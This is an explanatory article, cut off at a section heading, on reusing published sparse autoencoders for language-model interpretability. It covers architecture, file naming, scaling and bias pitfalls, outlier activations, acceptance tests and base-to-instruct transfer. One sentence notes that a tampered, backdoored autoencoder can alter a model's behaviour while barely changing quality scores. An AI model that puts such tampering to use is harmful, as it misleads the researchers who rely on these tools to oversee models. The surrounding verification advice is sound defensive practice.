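# Reusing sparse autoencoders trained by other people, and the assumptions that come with them

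## What a published sparse autoencoder is and what its file name leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, use SAEs to split a model's internal state into pieces that a person can name, such as French text or an apology. Google, Alibaba's Qwen team and several academic groups have published collections of trained SAEs, and most people who work with SAEs now download one instead of training their own.

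The people who trained a published sparse autoencoder chose which version of the model to train it on, what text to run through the model, how many directions to learn, and how many of those could be active at once. Anyone who uses the autoencoder inherits these choices, including the undocumented ones.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, has 36 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum,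 Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. An activation is the value of such a vector at one layer, for one token.

The 4,096 numbers are hard to interpret directly. SAEs rest on the hypothesis that an activation is roughly the sum of a few vectors from a very large set, and that each vector in the set stands for something. Lieberum and colleagues cite several lines of evidence for this hypothesis, though they also call SAEs an immature technique.

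### Encoder, sparsity rule, decoder

The encoder turns an activation x into a list of M feature activations, where M is much larger than the length of x:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder then tries to rebuild x from that list:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_enc works as a detector for one feature. Its product with x, plus a bias from b_enc, gives a raw score, and the sparsity rule σ sets most of the scores to zero. The result is the feature's activation on that token. A feature is active, or "fires", when its activation is above zero. Each feature also has a column in W_dec, which is a direction in the same space as x. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, sums the results and adds the constant vector b_dec.

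A feature (many papers say "latent") consists of an encoder row, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. Together the features form the dictionary, whose width is M. The SAE is trained without being given concepts for its features to represent. A person or another language model assigns a concept to a feature afterwards, typically by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, and that concept may not fit.

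Three sparsity rules are common. Early SAEs used a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The penalty pushes weak features to zero but also shrinks strong ones. TopK keeps the K largest scores on each token and discards the rest. JumpReLU keeps a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature. Unlike TopK, it lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

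For their JumpReLU dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues minimised this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The other term counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each. Because a count changes in jumps, it gives training no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one, called a straight-through estimator. For the next generation of Google's SAEs, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the penalty λ(2/T)(‖f(x)‖₀ − T)², which pushes the number of active features toward a chosen target T.

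### A dictionary with three features

Suppose that activations have only two numbers and that a dictionary has three features, with these decoder directions and labels:

- feature 1: (1, 0), "French"
- feature 2: (0, 1), "recipes"
- feature 3: (0.6, 0.8), "French recipes"

A token in a French cookbook produces the activation x = (3.2, 3.6). If the encoder rows equal the decoder directions and every bias is zero, the raw scores are 3.2, 3.6 and 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 3.6 = 4.8. TopK with K = 1 keeps only the largest, so f(x) = (0, 0, 4.8), and the decoder returns 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). The error is (0.32, −0.24), with a squared length of 0.16. JumpReLU with a threshold of 4 on every feature gives the same result. If only feature 3 is active, an L1 penalty of weight λ would shrink its best value from 4.8 to 4.8 − λ/2.

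Feature 1 at 3.2 plus feature 2 at 3.6 also rebuilds the same activation exactly, but it uses two active features instead of one. Under the JumpReLU loss, the single-feature description has a loss of 0.16 + λ and the two-feature description has a loss of 2λ, so the combined feature gives the lower loss whenever λ is above 0.16. In this toy case, whether "French recipes" shows up as one feature or two depends on λ, which the SAE's makers chose. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that something similar happens at full scale, where wide dictionaries may use features for frequent combinations of simpler ones.

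### How makers score a dictionary

L0 is the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means sparser activations. It is 1 in the example and mostly between 10 and 150 in recent releases. Two other measures describe reconstruction quality.

Unexplained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction misses. It equals the mean squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average in the toy example were zero, the figure for that one token would be 0.16/23.2, or about 0.7%.

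Loss increase measures how the SAE's reconstruction affects the model's behaviour. An experimenter runs text through the model, replaces the activation at one layer with the reconstruction, runs the later layers on it, and records how much worse the model predicts the next token.

SAEs with similar unexplained variance can increase the loss by different amounts. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable unexplained variance for SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but a consistently higher loss increase for those on the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because one layer's attention or MLP output is only a small fraction of the stream, so even a large error in it has a limited effect, whereas an error in the stream itself directly affects everything downstream.

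They computed both figures on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, excluding the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The scores may differ on other text, such as chat logs or source code. There is also no agreed measure of whether a dictionary's features are good, as both Google papers acknowledge.

### Steering and monitoring

People borrow SAEs mainly for two jobs. In steering, software adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction d to the activation h at some layer while the model generates text:

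h′ = h + αd

A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. With feature 3 of the toy dictionary and α = 5, the activation (3.2, 3.6) becomes (6.2, 7.6), and the later layers compute from this new activation. The Qwen team's technical report, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), describes a case where the model's reply to an English prompt contained stray Chinese text. The team found a Chinese-language feature that was highly active on the response, and suppressing it removed the stray Chinese.

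Monitoring leaves the model's computation alone and reads f(x). The simplest version, which the Qwen team used to detect toxic text, takes a small set S of features and flags a text if any of them fires on any token:

flag the text if max f_i(x_t) > ε, over all features i in S and all tokens t

The team set ε to 0, so the faintest activation counts.

The steering formula uses only the decoder direction and the monitoring rule uses only the encoder's output, so a feature may be fine for one job and poor for the other. Neither job requires an SAE. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained with labels directly on the activations, can do the monitoring, and a direction computed from contrasting examples can do the steering. Both require far fewer resources than training an SAE.

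### Why people download, and what there is to download

People reuse SAEs mostly because training them takes so much computation and storage. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs for their main release (over 2,000, counting the different sparsity levels), each on 4 to 16 billion tokens. This took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of disk space. Even for a single SAE, the activations for 8 billion tokens, from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, fill about 100 tebibytes. For the successor release, Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

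Published SAEs also let a small group study many models at once. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 27 published SAEs for models including GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma 3, Mistral and Llama.

The table below lists four large releases, each a published set of SAEs for one model family. A base model has been pretrained on text, and an instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and chat. Rollouts are text the model generates in response to prompts. In widths, K means 1,024, so 16K is 16,384 features.

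| Release | Models covered | Base or instruct | Training text | Widths | L0 | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers; 27B, three layers | Base; also instruct for 9B, three layers | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text; for instruct, the same documents in chat format | 16K to 1M | Several levels for each width | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | Base | SlimPajama, a public text collection | 32K, 128K | About 50 | Modified TopK |
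| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, all layers | Both | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text; for instruct, rollouts on public chat prompts | 16K and 256K; also 64K and 1M at four layers | Targets of 10 and 100; at four layers 10, 50 and 150 | JumpReLU with a target L0 |
| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B, all layers | Base, except instruct for Qwen3.5-27B | Undisclosed in-house pretraining data | 32K, 64K, 80K, 128K | 50 or 100 | TopK |

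Names containing "A3B" refer to mixture-of-experts models that use only about 3 billion of their parameters on any one token. The Google and Llama releases also contain SAEs for attention and MLP outputs, while Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream. There are also many smaller releases. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 3.3 70B, several of them made by one person.

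The training-text column is the most uneven. Anyone can download and inspect SlimPajama, the text used to train Llama Scope. The makers of the Gemma releases name a distribution that outsiders cannot sample, though the prompts used for the Gemma Scope 2 chat data are public. Qwen-Scope's makers describe its training text only as "in-house pretraining data".

### Reading a file name

One of the Qwen-Scope dictionaries has the name `SAE-Res-Qwen3-8B-Base-W64K-L0_100`. It breaks down as follows.

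- `SAE-Res`: a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream.
- `Qwen3-8B`: the model.
- `Base`: the base version of that model.
- `W64K`: a width of 65,536 features, which is 16 times the 4,096 numbers in an activation.
- `L0_100`: 100 active features per token. Because the rule is TopK, this is a fixed number here; for a JumpReLU dictionary an L0 is an average.

Such a name refers to a folder with one file per layer. According to Qwen's model card (the description page that accompanies a download) for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, each file holds only W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec. The card numbers the layers from 0 to 47, while *Qwen-Scope* numbers the same layers from 1 to 48, so "layer 30" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which numbering is in use.

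The name doesn't indicate what text the dictionary was trained on, and the card lists neither that text nor the number of training tokens. A user who wants to monitor medical conversations in Portuguese, for example, can't tell from Qwen's documents whether the training text included any.

The file name also omits the seed, which fixes the random numbers that training starts from. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that training the same SAE twice on the same data and model might yield different concepts. Researchers often compare two runs using the decoder cosine, which is the cosine of the angle between a feature's decoder direction in one run and a feature's decoder direction in the other. A value of 1 means that the two point the same way. This requires two runs with the same settings, but Qwen published only one per setting. McDougall and colleagues released extra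 seeds for some of their SAEs, but only for one combination of width and L0.

The Qwen team filtered out activations with extremely large norms (vector lengths) because they destabilised SAE training. *Qwen-Scope* reports that these outliers occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a sequence. The dictionary named above is therefore among those the filter affected most, and a user who runs it on every token will give it inputs of a kind that the team filtered out.

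The name can also leave the model version unclear. Qwen3.5-27B is the only model in the release whose SAEs come from the instruct version, but its sparser dictionary is named `SAE-Res-Qwen3.5-27B-W80K-L0_50`. The word "instruct" appears neither in that name nor in Qwen's card for the dictionary, which lists the "Base model" as "Qwen3.5-27B". The only clue is that the name lacks "Base". The card also repeats a sentence from the other cards saying that SAEs trained on base models are usually reasonable to use on later versions of the model, which is confusing here because this SAE was trained on the instruct version. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page, in the catalogue of the widely used loading library SAELens, lists the SAE's place in the model and its width for each layer, but not the model version.

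Google's names follow a different scheme but also leave out information. In the *Gemma Scope 2* model card for the 4B instruct model, the sample dictionary is `layer_12_width_16k_l0_small`, where "small" means a target L0 of 10 to 20, "medium" 30 to 60 and "large" 60 to 150. The exact figure is in a configuration file next to the weights. One sentence of the card describes the SAEs as trained on the 270M base model, and the sample code tries to load layer 12 from a folder that should hold only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, according to McDougall and colleagues' list. Both details would be right for the 270M model, so the text was probably first written for that model.

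None of this information is hard to supply. The card for *Safety Dictionary Top-K*, a much smaller release, covers most of it in a few lines. According to the card, the training data was half SlimPajama and half BeaverTails, a set of safety-related prompts. The target model generated the responses to those prompts in its own chat format. Every batch contained equal shares of base and instruct activations, and training used 500 million tokens.

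## Loading the file and reproducing its published scores

A published SAE can load without an error and still give worthless output if the activations it receives come from the wrong place in the model or have the wrong scale. Some features then never fire and others fire on everything, much as they would if the SAE itself were bad. Before drawing conclusions about the features, a user should rerun the published evaluations and check that the scores match.

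### Layer and site

An SAE's encoder accepts any vector of the right length. The sample code in SAELens's documentation loads a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and runs it without an error on random vectors of 2,304 numbers per token. The residual stream has the same width at each of the model's 26 layers, so the SAE also runs without an error on activations from layer 11.

Qwen's two numbering schemes can cause off-by-one mistakes. McDougall and colleagues count from zero, so their layer 0 is the first block after the embedding. Mistakes can also happen because some SAEs read the stream where it enters a block instead of where it leaves. For example, one published GPT-2 SAE has the location `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, which is the vector that leaves block 7 and enters block 8. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so an SAE applied to the wrong layer will probably give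 mediocre scores instead of absurd ones.

The site within a layer matters too. Google's MLP dictionaries take the MLP's output after the normalisation step that follows it. The output before that step has the same number of dimensions but a different scale.

### Scale and bias

A JumpReLU feature with zero bias, a threshold of 2 and a raw score of 3 on some token fires at 3. If the input activation is half its proper size, the score drops to 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the feature doesn't fire. With TopK and zero biases, the same mistake halves every score but doesn't change their ranking, so a feature that should fire at 3 still fires, at 1.5. A monitor that counts any activation above zero still counts that token, but one that counts only activations of at least 2 misses it.

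With nonzero biases, rescaling the activation can also change how the features rank. Suppose K = 1, feature A gets a score of 4 from the activation and has no bias, and feature B gets 1 from the activation plus a bias of 2. The autoencoder selects A, since 4 is greater than 3. If the activation is halved, it selects B, since 2.5 is greater than 2.

Makers rescale activations during training for a good reason. As Lieberum and colleagues explain, raw activation lengths vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so a sparsity penalty tuned on one layer would be wrong for another. They divided the activations by a constant C that made the mean squared length 1, and subtracted the decoder bias before the encoder. In training, then, their SAE computed

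f = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc(x/C − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = C(W_dec f + b_dec)

where x is the raw activation. Afterwards they folded both steps into the file by replacing three sets of parameters:

b_enc′ = C b_enc − C W_enc b_dec

b_dec′ = C b_dec

θ′ = Cθ

The two weight matrices do not change. With the new parameters, the encoder takes raw activations, and every score and threshold is C times as large as in training, so the same features fire. McDougall and colleagues did the same for Gemma Scope 2.

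Suppose activations were divided by C = 50 in training, and one feature's encoder row has a dot product of 200 with the raw activation and 1 with b_dec. Its encoder bias is 0.5 and its threshold is 2. In training, its score was 200/50 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so it fired. In the folded file, the bias is 25 − 50 = −25 and the threshold is 100. The score is now 200 − 25 = 175, which is 50 times 3.5, and the feature still fires.

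A user who has read that training normalised the activations may divide by 50 again, even though the constant is already folded in. The score becomes 4 − 25 = −21 against a threshold of 100, so this feature does not fire, and neither do most others in the dictionary. The opposite error is to pass raw activations when the maker did not fold the constant in. The score is then 199.5 against a threshold of 2, and almost any feature whose row points even slightly toward the activation will fire.

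Bias mistakes do less damage and are harder to spot. A loader that subtracts the decoder bias from the input of a folded file takes another 50 off the score. The feature above still passes its threshold at 125, but one that should have scored 140 drops to 90, below its threshold. If the file needs the subtraction and the loader skips it, this feature's score is too high. In SAELens, `normalize_activations` controls the normalization and `apply_b_dec_to_input` controls the bias subtraction, and a user should check both against the maker's description.

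Folding the scale into the weights only works if the scale is the same for every token. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 subtract the mean of each activation's coordinates and then divide by the activation's length. Both values vary by token, so no fixed change to the weights can replace these steps. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured dozens of published dictionaries and had to apply these steps by hand for OpenAI's, but used the Gemma Scope weights unchanged. A single repository can contain both kinds. In the community release *olmo 3 7b think saes*, files whose names end in `layernorm` need layer normalisation at run time, while files ending in `raw` take activations unchanged.

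The library version can also determine which case applies. According to a copy of the SAELens changelog on Safety CLI, a service that checks Python packages, the library's training code did not fold in its estimated scaling factor until a certain release, so older files may still need it. A Safety CLI page for a later release lists a correction to the width SAELens had recorded for some Llama Scope dictionaries. Since version 6, the loading call has returned only the SAE instead of three objects. The sample code in Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* card is still written for three, but according to SAELens's migration guide, such code should keep working, with a warning.

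### Outlier activations

Many language models produce activations with far larger norms on a few tokens, especially the first in a text, than on other tokens. Early MLP layers write huge values into a handful of coordinates at these tokens, largely regardless of the text's content, and these values cause later tokens to attend to them. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

A few outlier activations can dominate SAE training because the loss squares the error. An activation 100 times the usual length, reconstructed with the same relative error, adds 10,000 times as much to the loss. The Qwen team filters out outliers for this reason, but *Qwen-Scope* doesn't give the cutoff.

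Delisle and Tan tried several cutoffs on six of the team's dictionaries for Qwen3-8B-Base, using 128-token passages of Wikipedia text. Removing every activation more than 10 times the median length took out 0.8% of them, or about one per passage. The effect on unexplained variance was large:

| Layer | L0 | Unexplained variance, all tokens | Outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
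| 7 | 100 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| 18 | 50 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 18 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

At layer 7, a user who keeps every token would conclude that the SAE does worse than always guessing the average activation. At layer 30, the same mistake makes the SAE look better than it is. It appears to miss only 7% of the variation, but it misses over a quarter on ordinary tokens.

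The flattering case is the more common one in Delisle and Tan's main experiments, for which they trained their own TopK SAEs on ten models. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the activations' variance lay along one direction, the first principal component. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained variance U splits into two parts:

U_total = w U_first + (1 − w) U_rest

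The SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so U_first is close to zero and U_rest is about U_total/(1 − w). For GPT-2, w is 0.97, so the error outside the dominant direction is about 33 times the reported figure. The Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

This affects some published dictionaries more than others. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs (on normalised inputs), the two figures typically differ by 5% or less. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is typically 2.1 times the overall error. One of its 16K dictionaries for layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B leaves 12% of the variance unexplained overall and 27% outside that direction.

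The dominant direction also distorts rankings of features by importance, measured as the rise in the model's loss when one feature is set to zero. An SAE can represent the direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel out. The TopK loss does not favor either option, so each training run learns a different group. Zeroing one feature in a group breaks the cancellation, which makes that feature look very important. In the five worst-affected models, 44 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features had no counterpart in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

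A simple filter can improve the feature ranking from a borrowed dictionary. Delisle and Tan dropped from the ranking every feature whose decoder direction had a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with the first principal component. This removed less than 4% of the live features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred across runs. Filtering also made top-ranked features better, though still unreliable, at switching a model's choice between "is" and "are". Features from the original ranking never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, while features from the filtered ranking succeeded 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively.

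Skipping the first token is the usual way to avoid outliers, but whether it works depends on the model and the tokenizer settings. It cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. When Delisle and Tan turned off the start token that Llama's tokenizer normally adds, the share was still 91% after skipping the first position. Chat formats add more outliers. Lieberum and colleagues left out the tokens that open the user's turn when they trained SAEs on the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B, because these tokens have much larger norms. Outliers also spoiled some results in a 2024 study of moving SAEs from base to chat models. Filtering by norm is therefore safer than filtering by position, though the cutoff needs checking at each layer. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B-Base, a cutoff of 20 times the median norm removed nothing.

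When the SAE's output goes back into the model, outlier tokens need to be handled there as well as left out of the average. Delisle and Tan trained one set of SAEs on GPT-2 activations with the outliers filtered out and another on all the activations. On ordinary tokens the filtered set was marginally better, with 9.3% unexplained variance against 9.4%. But when the reconstruction replaced every token's activation, the model's loss was 5.32 with the filtered set and 4.11 with the unfiltered one. Someone who splices in a dictionary like Qwen-Scope's should keep the model's own activations on the outlier tokens.

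### The acceptance test

A user can check that the file has loaded correctly by recomputing L0, unexplained variance and loss increase on the exact model the release was made for, with text as close as possible to what its makers used, and comparing the results with the published figures. This check should pass before the user tries their own chat logs or fine-tuned model. Otherwise they can't tell whether poor scores come from a loading fault or a genuine mismatch between dictionary and data.

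The makers of the Gemma releases have not published the text they used, so some disagreement with their scores is unavoidable. Delisle and Tan report L0 on Wikipedia text beside each release's own label, which gives an idea of how much to expect. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the 16K dictionaries labelled 41 and 82 measured 42.0 and 81.5. For layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, those labelled 100 and 75 measured 113.9 and 88.8. A gap of up to a fifth may therefore mean only that the text is different. The Llama Scope dictionaries measured 29 to 35 against a published figure of about 50, a gap that is harder to dismiss. It could come from the different text, the short passages, or a scale factor not yet applied to the weights. Llama Scope's training text is public, so anyone can rule out the first explanation.

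Passage length also needs to match the original evaluation. Delisle and Tan ran one published Pythia-160M dictionary on passages of 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens and got an unexplained variance of 2.4%, 6.3% and 11.9%. In shorter passages, first tokens make up a larger share of the data, and the outliers among them are easy to reconstruct. Unexplained variance outside the dominant direction hardly changed, going from 19.4% to 17.8%. Position affects reconstruction even without special tokens. Lieberum and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error starts near zero, climbs quickly over the first few tokens, and then keeps rising slowly in the residual stream.

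When the figures disagree, the pattern usually narrows down the cause:

| Result | Check first |
|---|---|
| JumpReLU, L0 far too low | Activations normalised twice, or decoder bias subtracted twice |
| JumpReLU, L0 far too high | Missing scale factor or missing bias subtraction |
| TopK, L0 correct but unexplained variance poor | Layer, site, scale and bias (TopK fixes L0, so a match proves little) |
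| Unexplained variance near or above 1, normal once the longest 1% of activations are gone | Outliers that the makers filtered out |
| Unexplained variance far better than published | Outliers left in, or passages too short |
| Unexplained variance normal, loss increase too high | Reconstructions replacing the first token or other outliers |

### What should match exactly

Reproduced scores are unlikely to match the published ones to the last digit. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tried to make every result of a small SAE study reproduce byte for byte and documented the obstacles. The study trains a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 numbers, then fits SAEs to it and tests them, which takes about three minutes in total on an ordinary processor. Bal compared runs by the SHA-256 hash of their result files, a short fingerprint that changes if even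 one byte does.

The first two runs had identical scientific results but different hashes, because the files also recorded how long each run took. After that was fixed, the hashes still varied between runs on a test server. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the optimiser's default settings allowed the order to vary. Fixing the order made runs on that server agree, but they still didn't match results from a Windows machine with the same version of PyTorch, the library that does the arithmetic. No setting makes the Windows and Linux builds round the same way, because they come from different compilers and use different maths libraries.

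Bal therefore promises identical files only within one fixed software environment. In other environments, it promises agreement to within 0.01% for continuous figures and to within 1 for counts that depend on a cutoff. The allowance for counts came from a test that counted how many of 22 known directions had a closely matching SAE feature, and how many of those matches never fired when their direction was present. For a deliberately poor SAE, the counts were 18 and 3 on Linux but 19 and 4 on Windows, because one feature was so close to both the matching threshold and the TopK cut that a rounding difference moved it across. The counts for the good SAE were the same on both systems.

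Bal's pipeline trains everything from scratch, so rounding differences can grow during training. A borrower only runs a finished file, so the file and the token numbers should match exactly, as should the L0 for TopK in nearly every case. The other scores will not match exactly, especially at low precision. Many people run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a single rounding can exceed Bal's 0.01%. Lieberum and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision and found that switching both model and SAE to bfloat16 made a negligible difference to loss increase at a given L0. Those results are averages, though, and a single feature near its threshold can still switch on or off, which matters if a monitor depends on it. It is simplest to run the acceptance test in 32-bit precision, then repeat it in the format that the real system will use.

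### The record to keep

Bal recommends tying an SAE to the exact model checkpoint and data on which someone validated it. That takes a written record. Neuronpedia's score pages are a reasonable model: Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page lists the passage length (128 tokens), the number format (bfloat16), the random seed (42), the batch sizes and the datasets next to the scores. How far to trust such benchmark scores is a separate matter. For a borrowed dictionary, the record should include:

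- the SHA-256 hash of the SAE file, and the repository and commit (the identifier of one saved version) it came from
- the model's repository and commit, and whether it is the base or instruct version
- the versions of SAELens, PyTorch and the library that runs the model, plus the operating system and hardware
- the layer, whether counting starts at 0 or 1, and the site
- any scaling or bias subtraction applied at run time
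- which tokens the user filtered out and by what rule, and whether the tokenizer added a start token
- the text sample, passage length and number format
- the three scores, beside the published ones

The hash and source also matter for security. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tampered SAE can change a model's behaviour while barely changing some quality scores.

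## Applying a dictionary to a different version of the model

The acceptance test uses the exact model a dictionary was trained on. Most people then want to use the dictionary on another version: the instruct model, a copy fine-tuned for a particular job, or a compressed copy that fits on a smaller machine. Most of the dictionaries in Llama Scope, Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope were trained on base models, and Qwen's model cards describe using them on later versions as usually reasonable. Experiments since 2024 mostly support this for reconstruction, but they give much less reason to assume that a feature still fires in the same situations.

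### Early tests on three pairs of models

In 2024, four interpretability researchers trained SAEs on the base and instruct versions of three small models, then applied each SAE to the other version of the same model. They trained each SAE on residual stream activations from a middle layer, using text from the Pile, a public text collection. They tested the SAEs on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the Pile, without chat formatting, and excluded outlier activations, which made up less than 1% of tokens.

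| Model | SAE trained on | Applied to | L0 | Unexplained variance | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | base | base | 95 | 31.9% | 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | instruct | base | 72 | 47.4% | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B | instruct | instruct | 101 | 30.8% | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | base | instruct | 126 | 39.1% | 0.10 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | base | base | 22 | 25.6% | 0.36 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | instruct | base | 44 | 30.1% | 0.38 |
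| Qwen1.5 0.5B | instruct | instruct | 27 | 23.9% | 0.43 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | base | instruct | 18 | 40.8% | 0.24 |
| Gemma v1 2B | base | base | 39 | 22.4% | 0.45 |
| Gemma v1 2B | instruct | base | 6,928 | about 266,000% | 96.19 |
| Gemma v1 2B | instruct | instruct | 60 | 20.9% | 0.06 |
| Gemma v1 2B | base | instruct | 219 | 1,599% | 6.99 |

On the Mistral instruct model, the base SAE increased the loss by 0.10, only slightly more than the 0.08 from the model's own SAE. The difference in reconstruction was larger, with the base SAE explaining 60.9% of the variance and the instruct SAE 69.2%. Transfer in the other direction was worse. On the base model, the instruct SAE increased the loss by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the base SAE.

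For Qwen, the base SAE increased the instruct model's loss less than the instruct model's own SAE did, but it left far more of the variance unexplained.

Transfer failed completely for Gemma v1 2B. On the instruct model, the base SAE's error was 16 times that of always guessing the average activation. The group attributes this to an unusually large difference between the weights of the model's base and instruct versions.

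The group also ran about 50 instructions through the Mistral instruct model and scored the SAEs on its responses. The base SAE left 50.3% of the variance unexplained, and the instruct SAE left 45.6%. For each SAE, the unexplained variance was 11 to 15 percentage points higher on these responses than on web text, while using the base SAE instead of the instruct one raised it by only 5 to 8 points.

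These figures exclude outliers, which can differ between versions of a model. In the Qwen base model every outlier was a start token, but in the instruct model 71% were other tokens among the first ten positions. With outliers included, the base SAE left 67.8% of the variance in the Mistral instruct model unexplained, compared with 39.1% without them. Training the SAE further on 5 million tokens of instruct activations reduced this to 34.6%, close to the 30.6% of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

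### Loss increase can hide a poor fit

Gemma Scope repeated the comparison on a larger and newer model. It used both the base and the instruct SAEs to reconstruct the activations of the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B on 1,024 responses that the model had written. The base SAEs increased the loss only slightly more than the instruct SAEs did, but the gap in unexplained variance was wider. The paper tentatively suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight of existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that hardly affect next-token prediction. A base SAE that missed these new features would leave more variance unexplained but barely increase the loss.

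This matters because people often borrow an SAE to find something uncommon, such as a sign of deception or a refusal. Such a feature may contribute little to the average loss.

Loss increase is even less informative on the user's part of a conversation. Gemma Scope reports that inserting a base SAE there sometimes lowered the loss. Fine-tuning rewards a model for good responses, not for predicting what users will type, so the instruct model already predicts user text poorly. Gemma Scope also reports that rescaling the instruct activations to the average length of the base activations did not help.

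*Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) tested its base-model dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a public set of chat logs. At the same L0, the 128K dictionary at layer 15 increased loss by 0.162 on the base model and 0.090 on the instruct model. The paper warns against concluding that the dictionary fits the instruct model better, and attributes the smaller increase to the chat task being more robust to the errors the dictionary introduces. The instruct test measured only L0 and loss increase, not how much of the instruct model's variance the dictionaries miss.

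### The cost of new text and the cost of a new model

Moving a dictionary from a base model reading web pages to an instruct model reading chats changes both the text and the model. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) measured the two changes separately. It used six models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B) and three layers in each, at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the model's depth.

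For every layer they trained a TopK SAE on the base model, with 65,536 features, K = 100 and 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama. They then measured its unexplained variance in three settings:

- the base model on SlimPajama
- the base model on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations
- the instruct model on the same conversations

Changing the text added about 5% to the unexplained variance. Changing the model as well added another 2–3%, for a total of 7–8%. The transferred SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the instruct models with 0.5 billion tokens of chat. The real gap may be wider, since the instruct SAEs had only a quarter as much training data.

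Galichin and colleagues don't specify whether these figures are percentage points or percentages of the starting value. If a dictionary misses 20% of the variance on the model it was trained on, an increase of 8 points raises that to 28%, but a relative increase of 8% raises it only to 21.6%. The fact that the separate increases add up to the total doesn't show which is meant, because small relative increases nearly add up too. Percentage points are more likely, because the gap between the two SAEs on the Mistral instruct model in 2024 was 8.3 points, which is close to 9, while the relative gap was 27%.

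On either reading, changing the text degraded the results about twice as much as changing the model. The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with very little degradation in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. This is encouraging for users of Qwen-Scope, but they can't rely on it because Qwen-Scope covers later generations of the model, and in the 2024 tests the base SAE for Qwen1.5 0.5B explained 17 points less of the instruct model's variance than the native SAE did.

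### The same reconstruction quality from different features

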